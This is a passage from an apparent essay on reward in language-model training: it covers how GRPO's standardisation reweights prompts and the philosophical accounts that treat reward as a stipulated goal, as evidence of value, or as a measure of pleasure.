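A prompt has the most weight in training when half of the model's responses to it are right, whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. A prompt with one right response in eight gets 66 per cent of that maximum weight with the division, and 44 per cent without it. So although standardisation discards the importance that a developer assigned to each prompt, it gives more relative weight to very easy and very hard ones. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known success rates, it raises the share of the training signal from such prompts from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. They also estimate that in 44 per cent of groups of eight, the responses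 would be all right or all wrong and so provide no training signal.

These results show that some variance is necessary and that more of it means larger steps, but not that more variance produces a better model. In Bay and Yearick's training run on 6,000 simulated prompts, each with a single adjustable probability of success, GRPO improved the hardest prompts while the version without the division stalled on them. When rewards are on a continuous scale, noise also raises the variance and produces larger steps in random directions. Multiplying every reward by 100 raises the variance 10,000-fold. GRPO cancels this change exactly, but without the division, the change acts much like a higher learning rate.

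### A goal or evidence about one

Whether it matters that an algorithm discards the size of a reward depends on what the number was meant to represent. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, describes the usual view in machine learning that researchers design the reward to communicate what they want the system to achieve. On this view, a reward of 1 for a passed test is a stipulation, like a goal in football, so it can't be inaccurate, only a poor way of getting what the researchers wanted.

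de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a different account for humans and other animals. He argues that theories of reward ask one thing to do two jobs. It has to be a simple signal that drives learning, like the taste of sugar, and it also has to be what the agent ultimately aims for. If the signal is the aim, the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces the signal. If the aim is a sophisticated goal, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how someone learned to want it without already having an aim to learn from.

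His solution is to separate the reward signal from what the agent aims for. The signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, just as light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. The agent aims for basic value, so a signal from a pleasure button is misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. Other evidence can also change the agent's estimate of basic value. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, before taking a bite.

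De Font-Reaulx's claim is about natural agents, but it fits a reward model's score better than the stipulation view does. Developers train the model to estimate something about people's judgements, so its scores can be wrong. But treating rewards as evidence requires more than a correct ranking. De Font-Reaulx notes that a standard learning algorithm still converges on the right values if each signal equals the basic value on average. Signals that are only in the right order don't meet this condition, and they can reverse a comparison of averages, as the two codings of annotators' grades did.

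De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its magnitude. The axioms of difference measurement were meant to test whether anything in an annotator's mind has that structure.

### Reward and pleasure

Brian Tomasik, who takes the moral status of systems in training seriously, explains on his website, Reducing Suffering, that the size of a reward alone can't be read as an amount of pleasure for the system. An algorithm with rewards of 1,000, 999 and 0 makes the same trade-offs as one with rewards of 1, 0.999 and 0. An agent whose rewards run from −10 to 2 doesn't necessarily have more at stake than one whose rewards run from −1 to 0.2, because a programmer could rewrite the second range as −1,000 to 200 without changing what the agent does.

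The zero point is just as arbitrary when episodes have a fixed length. Tomasik describes a program that learns to balance a pole. It gets 0 when the pole is upright, −1 when it tilts and −1,000 when it falls, so it seems to receive only punishment. Adding 1,000 to each reward gives 1,000, 999 and 0, none of which is negative. If the program always runs for the same number of steps, it behaves identically under both sets of rewards. Anyone who reads the numbers as pleasure has to say that the program suffers under the first set and is happy under the second.

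The argument shows that a claim about how much pleasure the program feels needs a further premise to fix a zero and a unit, which the reward function can't supply. It doesn't prove that the program feels nothing. Tomasik considers a few candidates for the missing premise. For example, if rewards came only in discrete steps, a system with more steps might have an objectively larger range. His best guess is that conscious pleasure involves broadcasting a reward signal throughout a brain and everything the signal then sets off. He also cites neuroscience that separates learning from liking, in which changing dopamine levels altered how much animals wanted a reward but often not how much they seemed to enjoy it.

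Under GRPO, either a response's reward or its advantage could be taken as the measure of pleasure. If three responses in a group get rewards of 101, 102 and 103, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the advantages in any group add up to zero. If the reward measures pleasure, all three responses were pleasant, but if the advantage does, one was unpleasant. A premise about broadcasting would be hard to apply to either number, because the language model doesn't receive them as inputs. A separate program calculates the rewards and advantages after the response is finished, then uses the advantages to adjust the model's parameters.
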